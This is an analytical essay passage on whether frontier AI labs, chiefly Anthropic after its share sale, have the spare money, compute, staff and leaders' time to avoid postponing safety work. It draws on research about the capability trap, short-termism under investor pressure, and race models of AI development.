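After its share sale, Anthropic faces pressure to meet the earnings forecasts that stock analysts publish for listed companies. Investors punish companies that miss these forecasts, a pressure private companies mostly escape. *The Impacts of Performance Relative to Analyst Forecasts and Analyst Coverage* (Gentry and Shen, 2013) tested whether managers respond by cutting R&D, using data on 2,539 US manufacturing firms from 1979 to 2005.

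Firms that missed their forecasts spent less on R&D the next year, though not by much. When a firm missed its forecast by 100 percent, its R&D the next year was lower by about 0.3 percent of sales, compared with average R&D of 5.6 percent of sales. Later R&D was also lower the further firms exceeded their forecasts, but this effect was about half as large. Gentry and Shen suggest that managers were preparing for the higher forecasts that follow a good year.

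Two other results are more encouraging for the buffer theory. Among firms that had missed their forecasts, those with more available slack spent more on R&D. Among firms that had met them, the relationship was small and could easily have been chance. This is roughly what one would expect if slack matters most when a firm is in trouble. Cuts to R&D were also smaller when more analysts followed the firm. Gentry and Shen argue that investors like R&D and that managers followed by many analysts are afraid to be caught cutting it.

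The researchers never saw the managers' decisions, so they could only infer the motive. They also couldn't tell which projects the firms cut, and some may have deserved to be cut.

### Why R&D is an imperfect stand-in

Firms have more reason to spend on R&D and other innovation than on safety work, because innovation could eventually bring in revenue. A firm that will spend its spare cash on a new product may not spend it on an emergency plan.

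The problem is worse for AI labs because capability research counts as R&D. A lab that behaved exactly like the firms in *Buffer or Enabler?* could put all of its spare capacity into a stronger model and none into safety. That would count as long-term investment, and the lab might need more safety work because its model was stronger.

The protective effect of analysts may not carry over to safety work either. Listed companies usually report R&D as a separate expense, so analysts can notice a cut. Companies don't have to report safety spending separately, and an analyst who did see the figure might question why it was so large. The research therefore gives modest support to the idea that spare capacity protects long-term work in general, but much weaker support to the idea that it protects safety work. Studies of injuries in firms under financial strain are a closer comparison.

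### Cash: plentiful now, promised later

Anthropic's share sale required it to publish accounts, so its resources are easier to inspect than those of other labs. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this loss came from a rise in the company's share price, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put the 2025 loss at $42 billion, of which $34 billion was a similar accounting charge.

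A large reported loss is therefore weak evidence about whether the lab can pay for a security upgrade. Mowshowitz's estimate of $131 billion on hand predates the share sale. Under the sale's filed terms, nearly all the shares came from the company rather than earlier investors, so nearly all the proceeds go to the company. Adding them brings the total to roughly $210 billion. In an invented example, 200 safety staff at $1 million each per year would cost $200 million, or about 0.1% of that total.

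Anthropic also has potential slack. Forlini lists possible financing from infrastructure partners in 2026, the largest being $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

Anthropic's finances will be tighter in future because it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute. Estimates of the total differ. Dina gave $518 billion, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. They may differ partly because they count different things. Forlini separately describes up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres. Adding both to Forlini's total gives about $790 billion to $810 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure.

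On that count, the $210 billion covers about a quarter of the commitments. Some of them run for up to 20 years, and Anthropic expects to pay them mostly from sales. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. If sales disappoint, managers will look for costs to cut. They mostly can't cut the compute contracts, but they might be able to cut a team working on alignment for later models.

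### Compute: one pool with a queue

Labs can't get more compute quickly, even when they have the money. They often have to order it before they know how much their customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. They risk losing money on idle chips if they order too much and turning customers away if they order too little. Anthropic's chief executive said the company planned for roughly tenfold growth in early 2026 but grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO*, a weaker source that relays a television network's report.

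By April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reported that some business customers had moved to competitors. It also cited a cloud executive who said buyers had claimed all the electric power available through 2026. Anthropic has since signed large contracts for more capacity, but some of it arrives only between 2028 and 2031. Several of its main suppliers also build competing AI products, and Forlini notes that they could put their own needs first.

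Anthropic reserves no fixed share of its chips for safety. In a filing quoted by Gan, it describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning the capacity is interchangeable, which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity.

When a lab can use the same chips for research and for customers, it is technically easy to give safety researchers more compute without building a separate data centre, but also easy to take that compute back. If a launch brings more customers than expected, the lab can move chips from an alignment experiment to serving customers within a day. Someone with authority has to decide to keep the chips on the experiment, and leaders may have to make that decision again at every launch.

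Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what a lab would lose by moving compute from paying customers to safety. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan calculated that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute. If that ceiling applies to the same accounts, each dollar of compute for those customers brought in at least $6.70 of revenue on average. Moving one percent of all compute to safety would then have meant using about $90 million of compute and giving up roughly $600 million in sales. The loss might be smaller, because the customers a lab turns away first may be the ones who pay least.

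This comparison assumes that the compute would otherwise serve customers. It could instead come from capability research, without reducing sales in the current quarter. Anthropic has no slack in compute if training the next model counts as a need of its current operations. Otherwise, it has a great deal, which its leaders have chosen to use for that training.

The leaders would probably say that training is necessary. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless it gets its models to improve themselves. On that reasoning, a company can treat nearly any amount of compute as a requirement. More chips won't create slack if the company uses each delivery for a larger training run.

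### Specialists and leaders' time

The evidence on staffing is much weaker. Neither Olson's rough industry-wide estimate nor the labs' job vacancies show what share of any one lab's staff works on safety.

In principle, a lab can hire specialists faster than it can build a data centre. But security engineers who can protect model weights against a foreign intelligence service are hard to find, and labs compete for them. New staff also need training, usually from the people already doing the urgent work, so spending more on hiring helps only after a delay, which may last months.

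Leaders' time is even harder to buy, and raising money can use it up. Anthropic's prospectus ran to 318 pages, and the company filed its third amendment 22 days after publishing the first version. Lawyers and bankers surely did most of the drafting, but executives are responsible for every page and have to meet the investors. The share sale therefore probably brought in cash but left executives with less time for other work for at least a few weeks.

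Argilés-Bosch and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that linked workplace accidents to lower long-term profits. They suggest that accidents use up managers' slack by pulling them away from planning to restore daily operations. An outage or a break-in at a lab could do the same.

### Rich and still short

When a project needs several resources at once, it is limited by the one in shortest supply relative to its needs. In an invented example, a safety project needs $20 million, 2,000 chips for a month, 30 engineer-months of work and 10 hours of leaders' time. The lab has just raised $10 billion but can spare only 200 chips, 15 engineer-months and 5 hours of leaders' time.

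The lab has 500 times the money the project needs, but only half the engineers, half the leaders' time and a tenth of the chips. If the project needs all four in fixed proportions, the lab can do only a tenth of it. Raising another $10 billion would not help this quarter. Another 800 chips would let the lab do half the project, but any more than that would not help unless the lab also freed up engineers and leaders.

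Real projects can adapt to shortages. Researchers can run smaller experiments, and contractors can do some of the engineers' work. The scarce resource also differs by task, since an internal audit hardly uses chips and an emergency plan mostly needs decisions from leaders. Saying that a lab has no slack, or that it has $131 billion, is therefore too vague to act on.

### How much goes to safety

Few figures show what share of a lab's resources goes to safety, and they count different things. The best one for compute is Anthropic's July 2026 estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research and development compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still held in July 2026, safety took about 4 percent of all the lab's compute.

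Safety and reliability work makes up a higher share of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,157 generative AI papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 383, or 18 percent, were identified with the help of an AI model as being about safety and reliability. The share for six leading US universities was 13 percent.

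Safety's 18 percent share of the companies' papers is not a reliable measure of its share of their research effort, because a paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took fifty people a year. Companies also have reasons to keep capability results secret from rivals, which would raise safety's share of what they publish. On the other hand, Strauss and colleagues left out the safety reports that accompany new models, and they note that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. Those could include embarrassing findings about safety.

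Strauss and colleagues' category is also much broader than non-urgent safety work. It includes testing before launch, which has a deadline, and research on making products more reliable, which helps to sell them. Corporate papers increasingly focused on alignment and testing, while work on problems such as bias declined. Only 4 percent of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. Strauss and colleagues plausibly blame commercial incentives for the gaps, but the share among university papers was only 6 percent, so these incentives can't be the whole explanation.

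| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | Safety's share of Anthropic's research and development compute in July 2026 | Eight days, with the lab's own labels |
| About 4 percent | The same work as a share of all Anthropic's compute | Combines a 2026 figure with a 2025 estimate |
| 18 percent | Safety and reliability papers among five companies' generative AI papers, 2020 to early 2025 | Ignores the cost of each paper and all unpublished work |
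| 5 percent | Safety's starting share of compute in Gan's model | An assumption, not a measurement |

The shares promised or proposed for safety are higher than the measured share of compute. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to alignment research. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. None of these numbers measures how much of the work was non-urgent, which is the part most likely to be put off.

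### Do AI researchers create slack?

AI systems now do much of the labs' research. IT之家 reported that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's internal research and development. If a lab can run thousands of AI researchers, they might seem to make up for a shortage of human specialists.

AI labour does add hours. Suppose a piece of safety research takes a person 100 hours, and an AI system can do 80 of them. The person still spends 20 hours choosing the question and checking the answer, so a researcher can finish five projects in the time one project used to take. But if the AI's mistakes are subtle and checking takes 15 hours longer, the researcher can finish just under three. Adding more AI systems won't raise that number, because the researcher's time is the limit.

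Labs can also use AI systems to check the work. This should go well where mistakes are easy to detect, such as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't. It is riskier in alignment research, where the question may be whether the AI system is trustworthy. A second copy of the same model could share the first copy's faults and therefore miss them.

AI systems that do research also need chips, both to run and to carry out experiments. Those chips come from the same pool used to serve customers and train models, so using AI to make up for a shortage of staff partly replaces it with a shortage of compute. This would be well worth doing for a lab with money, few specialists and idle chips, but Anthropic's filing describes demand above capacity.

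AI labour helps capability teams too. In Gan's scenario, the strongest model at the end of the 18 months does capability research ten times as fast as the first one did with the same compute. If anything like this happens, each chip becomes more valuable to the capability team, and its managers will object more strongly to lending chips to safety. Faster research also produces more models, and each one needs testing before launch. The extra AI labour may all go into that urgent work, leaving none for work that can wait.

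The gain probably depends on the task. An AI system can draft an emergency plan in an afternoon, but the lab's leaders still have to decide who may shut a model down. It can read every access record for an internal audit, but the auditors still have to judge whether they can trust a tool built by the people they are auditing. AI labour would probably help most with tasks that involve a lot of routine work, need little computing power and produce results that are easy to check, such as rewriting old code for a security upgrade. It could free several engineers within weeks on such tasks, but managers would still have to keep those engineers on security work when the next launch ran short of staff.

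## Why does a short postponement become permanent, especially during fast growth?

A manager who moves two security engineers to a launch usually means to move them back afterwards, but at many firms that never happens. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies to explain why. They call the problem the capability trap. Pressure for output leads people to cut upkeep and improvement, and the cuts lower performance, which raises the pressure.

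### Four loops

A team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, or how much it gets done per hour. When output falls short of a goal, managers can ask people to work harder, with longer hours or closer supervision, or help them work smarter, with training and better tools. Working 20 percent more hours might raise output by 20 percent, but only while the extra hours last. A better tool makes every later hour more productive. But improving a simple process takes months, improving a complex one like product development can take years, and the attempt may fail.

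When output falls short of the goal, people can close the gap by working harder or working smarter, and each response forms a feedback loop. Two more loops appear once people can't work any longer. In the first, they take shortcuts, using time set aside for upkeep and improvement to produce more, which closes the gap at first. In the second, capability then declines, the gap reopens, and people have even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call the second one the reinvestment loop because it can also run the other way, when better tools free up time that people spend on further improvement.

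As an invented example, suppose ten people at a lab test models before launch. They work 400 hours a week in total, with 320 spent on testing and 80 on maintaining and improving their tools. They run one test per hour of testing. Without the 80 hours of tool work, the tools would become 2 percent less useful every week as the models change. Then a launch runs late, so the team puts all 400 hours into testing.

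| Time | Hours of testing per week | Tests per hour | Tests per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 320 | 1.00 | 320 |
| Just after the change | 400 | 1.00 | 400 |
| 11 weeks later | 400 | 0.80 | 320 |
| 26 weeks later | 400 | 0.59 | 237 |
| The team resumes upkeep | 320 | 0.59 | 189 |
| 22 weeks after that | 320 | 0.74 | 237 |

For 11 weeks, which Repenning and Sterman call the grace period, the team does at least as well as before, and a manager could easily conclude that the upkeep was unnecessary. After half a year the team is running a quarter fewer tests than it did at the start, with no hours left to cut. Resuming the upkeep reduces the number further, to 189 tests a week. If the 80 hours add as much capability each week as they used to, the team needs another 22 weeks to get back to 237. A manager with a launch next month will probably not accept that delay.

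Repenning and Sterman's simulations show the same two patterns. Performance rises at first and then falls when the simulated managers favour working harder, and it falls before rising when they favour improvement work.

Their fieldwork covered telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil, cars and recreational products. In most of these organisations, the reinvestment loop ran downwards and stopped improvement programmes from getting started. Some programmes did well at first, but managers then cut staff or raised targets, which used up the time the programmes had saved. Landry and Sterman point out in *The Capability Trap* that working harder automatically takes time from improvement, while the time that improvement frees goes back into improvement only if managers choose to put it there.

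Case studies are good evidence of how the capability trap works, because the researchers could follow events inside the firms and interview both managers and engineers. They are weaker evidence of how common the trap is, because the researchers studied firms that were trying to improve and often struggling. Landry and Sterman also warn that not every downward spiral is a capability trap. For example, a power company that raises prices because it has lost customers may lose even more, even if its workers' skills and its equipment have not declined.

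### Why managers rarely notice

Managers can see output rise after they apply pressure, but they often can't see where the extra hours came from. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each employee. Employees find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When capability later falls, the manager blames the workers again and applies more pressure.

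Employees make this mistake more likely by hiding their shortcuts. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's delay would be discovered first. Firms also promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and those people then favoured others like themselves. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company who complained that prevention earned no such reward.

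The same thing could happen at a lab without anyone deciding to neglect safety. If the security team quietly drops its review of who can access the model weights, the launch still happens on time, and the leaders conclude that the team could spare the people.

### Two escapes

In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy fixing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. A team led by the manager Winston Ledet built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game. In a few hours, players who put more into planned maintenance saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved, a process that would take many months in a real plant.

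Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Nobody assigned the plants at random, so those that adopted the programme may already have had better managers. The gains were also hard to protect, because company-wide cost-cutting later took people away from the effort, as one member of Ledet's team had feared.

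The oil company BP used the game at its refinery in Lima, Ohio, from 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. BP had meanwhile announced that it would close the refinery, but another company bought it in 1998 and kept it open.

One team at the Lima refinery stopped it from burning off butane. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known about the problem and how to fix it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that there was no time for improvement and that it wouldn't make a difference anyway. An AI lab might likewise need only a couple of weeks to finish its emergency plan, even if everyone assumes they don't have the time. But Lima's case is unusually favourable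 because the savings were large and easy to count.

### The tipping threshold

Many firms postpone long-term work and survive, even though doing so can be dangerous. In one survey of chief executives and finance chiefs, 78 percent admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and several accounting studies found that firms which meet their earnings targets this way do well afterwards. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) offers an explanation based on a model in which a firm can cut long-term work with little harm as long as its capability stays above a tipping threshold. In the model, if capability falls below that threshold and managers keep cutting, the firm enters a self-reinforcing decline.

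The firm divides its effort between earning revenue now and building capability, which erodes without maintenance. When revenue falls short of what investors expect, managers shift effort towards revenue, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly they do so. When γ is 1 or less, managers protect capability well enough that it always recovers. When γ is above 1, recovery depends on a threshold that rises with γ.

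A calculation from the model's equations gives a sense of the size of this effect. Take a firm that does best with an even split of effort, and let c be its current capability as a fraction of the best level. When there is no outside shock, the share of effort that goes to revenue is:

u = 0.5 × c^(1 − γ), up to a maximum of 1

Capability then grows if 2(1 − u) is larger than c, and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose a bad year has left the firm with half its best capability, so c is 0.5. If γ is 1.5, managers put 71 percent of effort into revenue, 2(1 − u) is 0.59, and the firm slowly recovers. If γ is 1.75, they put in 84 percent, 2(1 − u) is 0.32, and capability keeps falling even though the bad year is over. The threshold below which capability keeps falling is about 38 percent of the best capability when γ is 1.5, and 72 percent when γ is 1.75.

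A slightly larger shock can also tip a firm into collapse. In one pair of simulations, with γ at 1.5, a firm recovered from a 25 percent shock to its revenue but collapsed after a 30 percent shock.

This makes it hard for managers to learn where the threshold is. Rahmandad and colleagues imagine a young manager who trims training in a first downturn, meets the target and earns praise. In the next downturn the manager cuts maintenance too, and earns more praise. The successes are real, but each one encourages a deeper cut, until one cut takes the firm past the threshold. Studying successful firms wouldn't help much, because that leaves out the firms that cut aggressively and failed. Among the simulated survivors, the most aggressive cutters had steady revenue and above-average returns, largely because they had been lucky with demand.

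In the simulations, most firms failed when swings in demand were moderate to large and managers responded strongly to them. Failure was also more likely when bad periods were long relative to how long a firm's capability lasted. A lab whose skills and tools go out of date within months could therefore be in danger after a much shorter crisis than a chemical plant would be.

The model's managers never change their behaviour, however badly things go. Rahmandad and colleagues accept that many real managers would eventually notice the problem, though perhaps too late. They also did not fit the model to data from real firms. The model explains how short-termism could be harmless most of the time and occasionally disastrous, but nobody can use it to calculate how many security reviews a particular lab can safely skip.

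### When a small effort is worse than none

Managers may postpone work even when they know it is valuable. Hazhir Rahmandad, who co-wrote *Making the Numbers?*, began to doubt that better-informed managers would avoid postponement after he advised a friend with a software start-up to invest in sound architecture and testing tools. The friend agreed that they were valuable, but said that investors would judge the company on its short-term results and that a delay would let competitors launch first. In *Connecting Strategy and System Dynamics*, Rahmandad (2015) recalls that this conversation led to a model with two kinds of capability.

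An operational capability, such as production or sales, earns money directly. A long-term capability, such as product design, makes later investment in the operational one more productive. Managers put a share f of their resources into the long-term capability and the rest into the operational one. They can also skip the long-term capability and solve each problem as it arises, which Rahmandad calls ad hoc problem solving.

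A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let performance, once everything has settled down, be:

(1 − f) × the larger of 1 and 3√f

The first factor is what remains for operations. The second is how productive that remainder is, which is 1 with ad hoc problem solving and 3√f with the long-term capability. A firm that invests nothing gets 1. At 5 percent, 3√f is only 0.67, so the firm still relies on ad hoc fixes and has wasted the 5 percent, for a result of 0.95. It has to invest about 16 percent to do better than a firm that invests nothing. The best result, about 1.15, comes from investing one-third.

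Now suppose the long-term capability lasts half as long. The same investment then maintains only half as much of it, so 3√f becomes 3√(f/2).

| Share invested for the long term | Result with the full lifetime | Result with half the lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 percent | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 percent | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| One-third | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Half | 1.06 | 0.75 |

With half the lifetime, the best result that makes any use of the long-term capability is about 0.82, so the firm should invest nothing.

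The conclusion doesn't depend on the square root, which is only an illustration. Rahmandad's *Why myopic policies persist?*, an early version of the research, uses a logarithm and a long-term capability that lasts ten months on average. The best share to invest is then 24 percent, which earns the firm about $1.35 million a month, compared with $750,000 if it invests nothing. If the capability lasts five months instead, a firm that uses it earns at most about $420,000 a month under the same equations, so investing nothing is again the best choice.

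The formula may explain why cautious trials of long-term work disappoint people. Managers who see no gain from a small effort may give up on work that would have produced gains on a larger scale.

Even a large enough investment can look like a failure for a long time. In one of Rahmandad's simulations, a firm raised the share it gave to long-term work from 15 to 25 percent and took about 20 months to get back to its earlier performance. Another firm cut its share from 35 to 25 percent and improved at once. Both ended up at the same, higher level, but the second firm's managers would have concluded that cutting long-term work improves performance.

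### Growth and competition

These results assume that a firm has a fixed amount to invest. In practice, a firm that does well gets more, from its profits or from investors. When Rahmandad let resources grow with performance, the best share to put into long-term work fell from 24 to 9 percent. Money put into operations brings in returns sooner than money put into long-term work does, and the firm can reinvest those returns, including in long-term work.

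Growth also meant that small investments were no longer wasted, as they were in the earlier example, because even a small share of a fast-growing budget eventually builds a useful capability. But the simulated firms could no longer recover from a dip in performance, because it reduced their resources, which reduced performance further.

Competition lowered the percentage that it was best for a firm to invest, by an amount that depended on its rivals. Among 101 firms, each investing a different whole percentage from 0 to 100, the one that invested 9 percent eventually took over the market, because it could grow at the expense of many badly run rivals. When six firms invested between 0 and 15 percent, the winner invested 3 percent. With only two firms, the one that invested less always won. Rahmandad argues that if every firm chooses its policy knowing that the others are doing the same, they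 should all end up investing nothing, because each keeps trying to be slightly more short-term than its rivals.

The published version, Rahmandad (2012), *Impact of Growth Opportunities and Competition on Firm-Level Capability Development Trade-offs*, concludes that short-termism can persist even if managers are patient, unbiased and good at learning. This differs from the earlier account of the trap, at least about remedies. A game like Du Pont's can help managers who misunderstand the trade-off, but not those who understand it and are afraid of losing the market.

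Rahmandad regards the two explanations as compatible. According to the later account, the second is weaker when profits take time to become new investment, when returns to size diminish, or when a firm has a large enough cash reserve to survive a bad spell. In a large market with room for everyone to grow, a firm that invested 10 percent beat one that invested nothing, but in a saturated market the firm that invested nothing did better. The best time to build long-term capability may therefore be early, before growth means taking customers from rivals.

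### Labs that keep doubling

Frontier labs fit the fast-growth version of the model fairly well. Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Good results also bring in outside money quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment and said that weekly users of the company's coding product had more than tripled since the start of the year.

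Staff numbers have grown nearly as fast. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic went from 85 to 300 employees in 2023, while OpenAI went from 375 to 770. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff had therefore doubled about every eight months on average since the end of 2023. If nobody had left, half the staff would have been there for less than about eight months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported that the investor Paul Kedrosky puts median tenure at about nine months. This is only one outsider's estimate, but it is close to the calculated figure.

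Such growth shortens the life of anything that depends on what employees know. Suppose a lab trains everyone to respond to the theft of a model, and forgetting and departures reduce the share of staff who know the procedure by 5 percent a month. The training then lasts 20 months on average. If the lab also doubles in size every eight months and doesn't train the newcomers, the share falls by nearly 14 percent a month and the training lasts about seven months on average. This is a larger cut than the halving that was enough to make zero investment the best choice in the worked example.

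Replacing models every few months similarly shortens the useful life of safeguards. If a lab takes three months to build a safeguard that works only for one model, and replaces that model after four, the safeguard is useful for one month. Repenning and Sterman expected improvements to be shorter-lived where products and people change quickly, and both probably change as fast in AI as in any other industry.

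But some long-term work stays useful as a lab releases new models and hires more people. A monitoring method that works on ten successive models is worth more to a lab that releases models often, and a secure system for storing weights protects each new model. So fast growth is a better argument against work tied to one model or one group of employees than against long-term work in general. It may also be a reason to do the lasting work early, while there are fewer people to train and fewer systems to rebuild.

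AI systems could make this problem better or worse. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, a clear case of working smarter under pressure. But *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that plentiful AI output can hide a loss of human judgement and understanding. If so, AI could make the grace period longer and the eventual decline harder to see coming. That paper is conceptual and offers a mechanism more than a measurement of any lab.

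Labs also have an advantage over Rahmandad's simulated firms in their cash reserves. Anthropic's, for example, could carry it through a dip in performance that would eventually put a small start-up out of business. The AI market is also still growing, so by Rahmandad's reasoning now may be a good time for long-term investment. Whether leaders agree depends on how far behind competitors they think a pause would leave them.

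### Where a lab differs from a factory

In both models, long-term work eventually raises output. Some safety work at a lab does too, such as building better testing tools, which speed up launches, or making AI systems more reliable, which pleases customers. But an emergency plan or research on controlling AI systems much stronger than today's may never raise output. Rahmandad's model counts only the firm's own performance, so the best share of resources for work that never raises output is zero, even when resources are fixed and there are no rivals.

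Skipping such work therefore doesn't lower output either, so the reinvestment loop never starts and the work just stays undone. A narrower version of the trap could still form inside a safety team, even while the lab's sales are growing. If the team puts off fixing the causes of security incidents, it gets more incidents, and responding to them takes up the time it would have spent on the causes.

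The other difference is that Lima's managers could soon tell whether maintenance was helping, because they had hundreds of pump failures a year to count. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and postponing safety work doubles it to 2 percent. Over ten years, the lab would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure if it did the work and an 82 percent chance if it didn't. Even after ten years without a catastrophic failure, its leaders would have little evidence of whether postponing the work had raised the risk, and no lab has had ten years with models this capable.

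Infrastructure is a closer comparison than a factory because, as Landry and Sterman explain, its defects can build up without any sign until an accident. In January 2015, smoke from a fire in a Washington metro tunnel killed a passenger. Later that year, federal inspectors found that staff had missed scheduled maintenance and inspections, and that dirt had built up in the ventilation shafts. A lab can also find overdue security fixes or untrained staff by inspection, but it has no comparable way to check whether its alignment research is far enough along for the next model.

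The metro's managers could also repair the system after the accident. A lab might not have that chance with the worst failures. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Smaller incidents could still alert a lab's leaders in time if the people who see them report them and the small failures have the same causes as the large ones.

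## When is postponing safety work a rational choice?

A lab's leaders can understand the capability trap, have engineers to spare, and still decide to postpone safety work. That decision may be good for the lab and bad for everyone else, because a lab that slows down bears the whole commercial cost of the delay but gets only part of the benefit of the added safety. Economists model this conflict as a race. Society may also have reasons to want some safety work done later, even by a lab with no rivals.

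### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) presents an early model of the race, which later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

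A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures how much a team minds losing. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

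s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the chance falls to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five. Each team in this model makes its best choice given what the others do, and none is careless or short of resources.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm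 than good. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Competition also reduced long-term investment in Rahmandad's simulations, which did not include a risk of catastrophe.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, richer labs are not always safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety, but above the critical number of firms they make it more dangerous.

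### When fear of disaster slows the race

A catastrophe would also end a lab's own profits, which gives even a selfish lab a reason to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when that reason is strong enough. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a constant rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

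Let α (alpha) be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β (beta) the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. In the simplest version, the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. There are then three possibilities:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep pace with safety research, and racing forever is no longer stable.
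- In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, so a danger of 0.4 is too low to stop the race. If faster safety research raises g to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same danger can sustain pacing. This is because a firm that waits for safety research gives up less growth when that research moves quickly. If this carries over to real labs, a lab that postpones safety research also weakens its own commercial reason to slow down later.

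In the middle range, racing may be only slightly more profitable. In one of the paper's examples, if the rival races no matter what, a leader that slows until the rival catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races at once. Leaders of real labs have also described their choices as depending on what rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

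The models give different answers on whether labs should know more about each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with μ and e at 1 have a 67 percent chance of disaster if they know both capabilities, compared with 50 percent if they know neither, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The difference probably comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use the information only to decide how hard to race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond when a rival speeds up.

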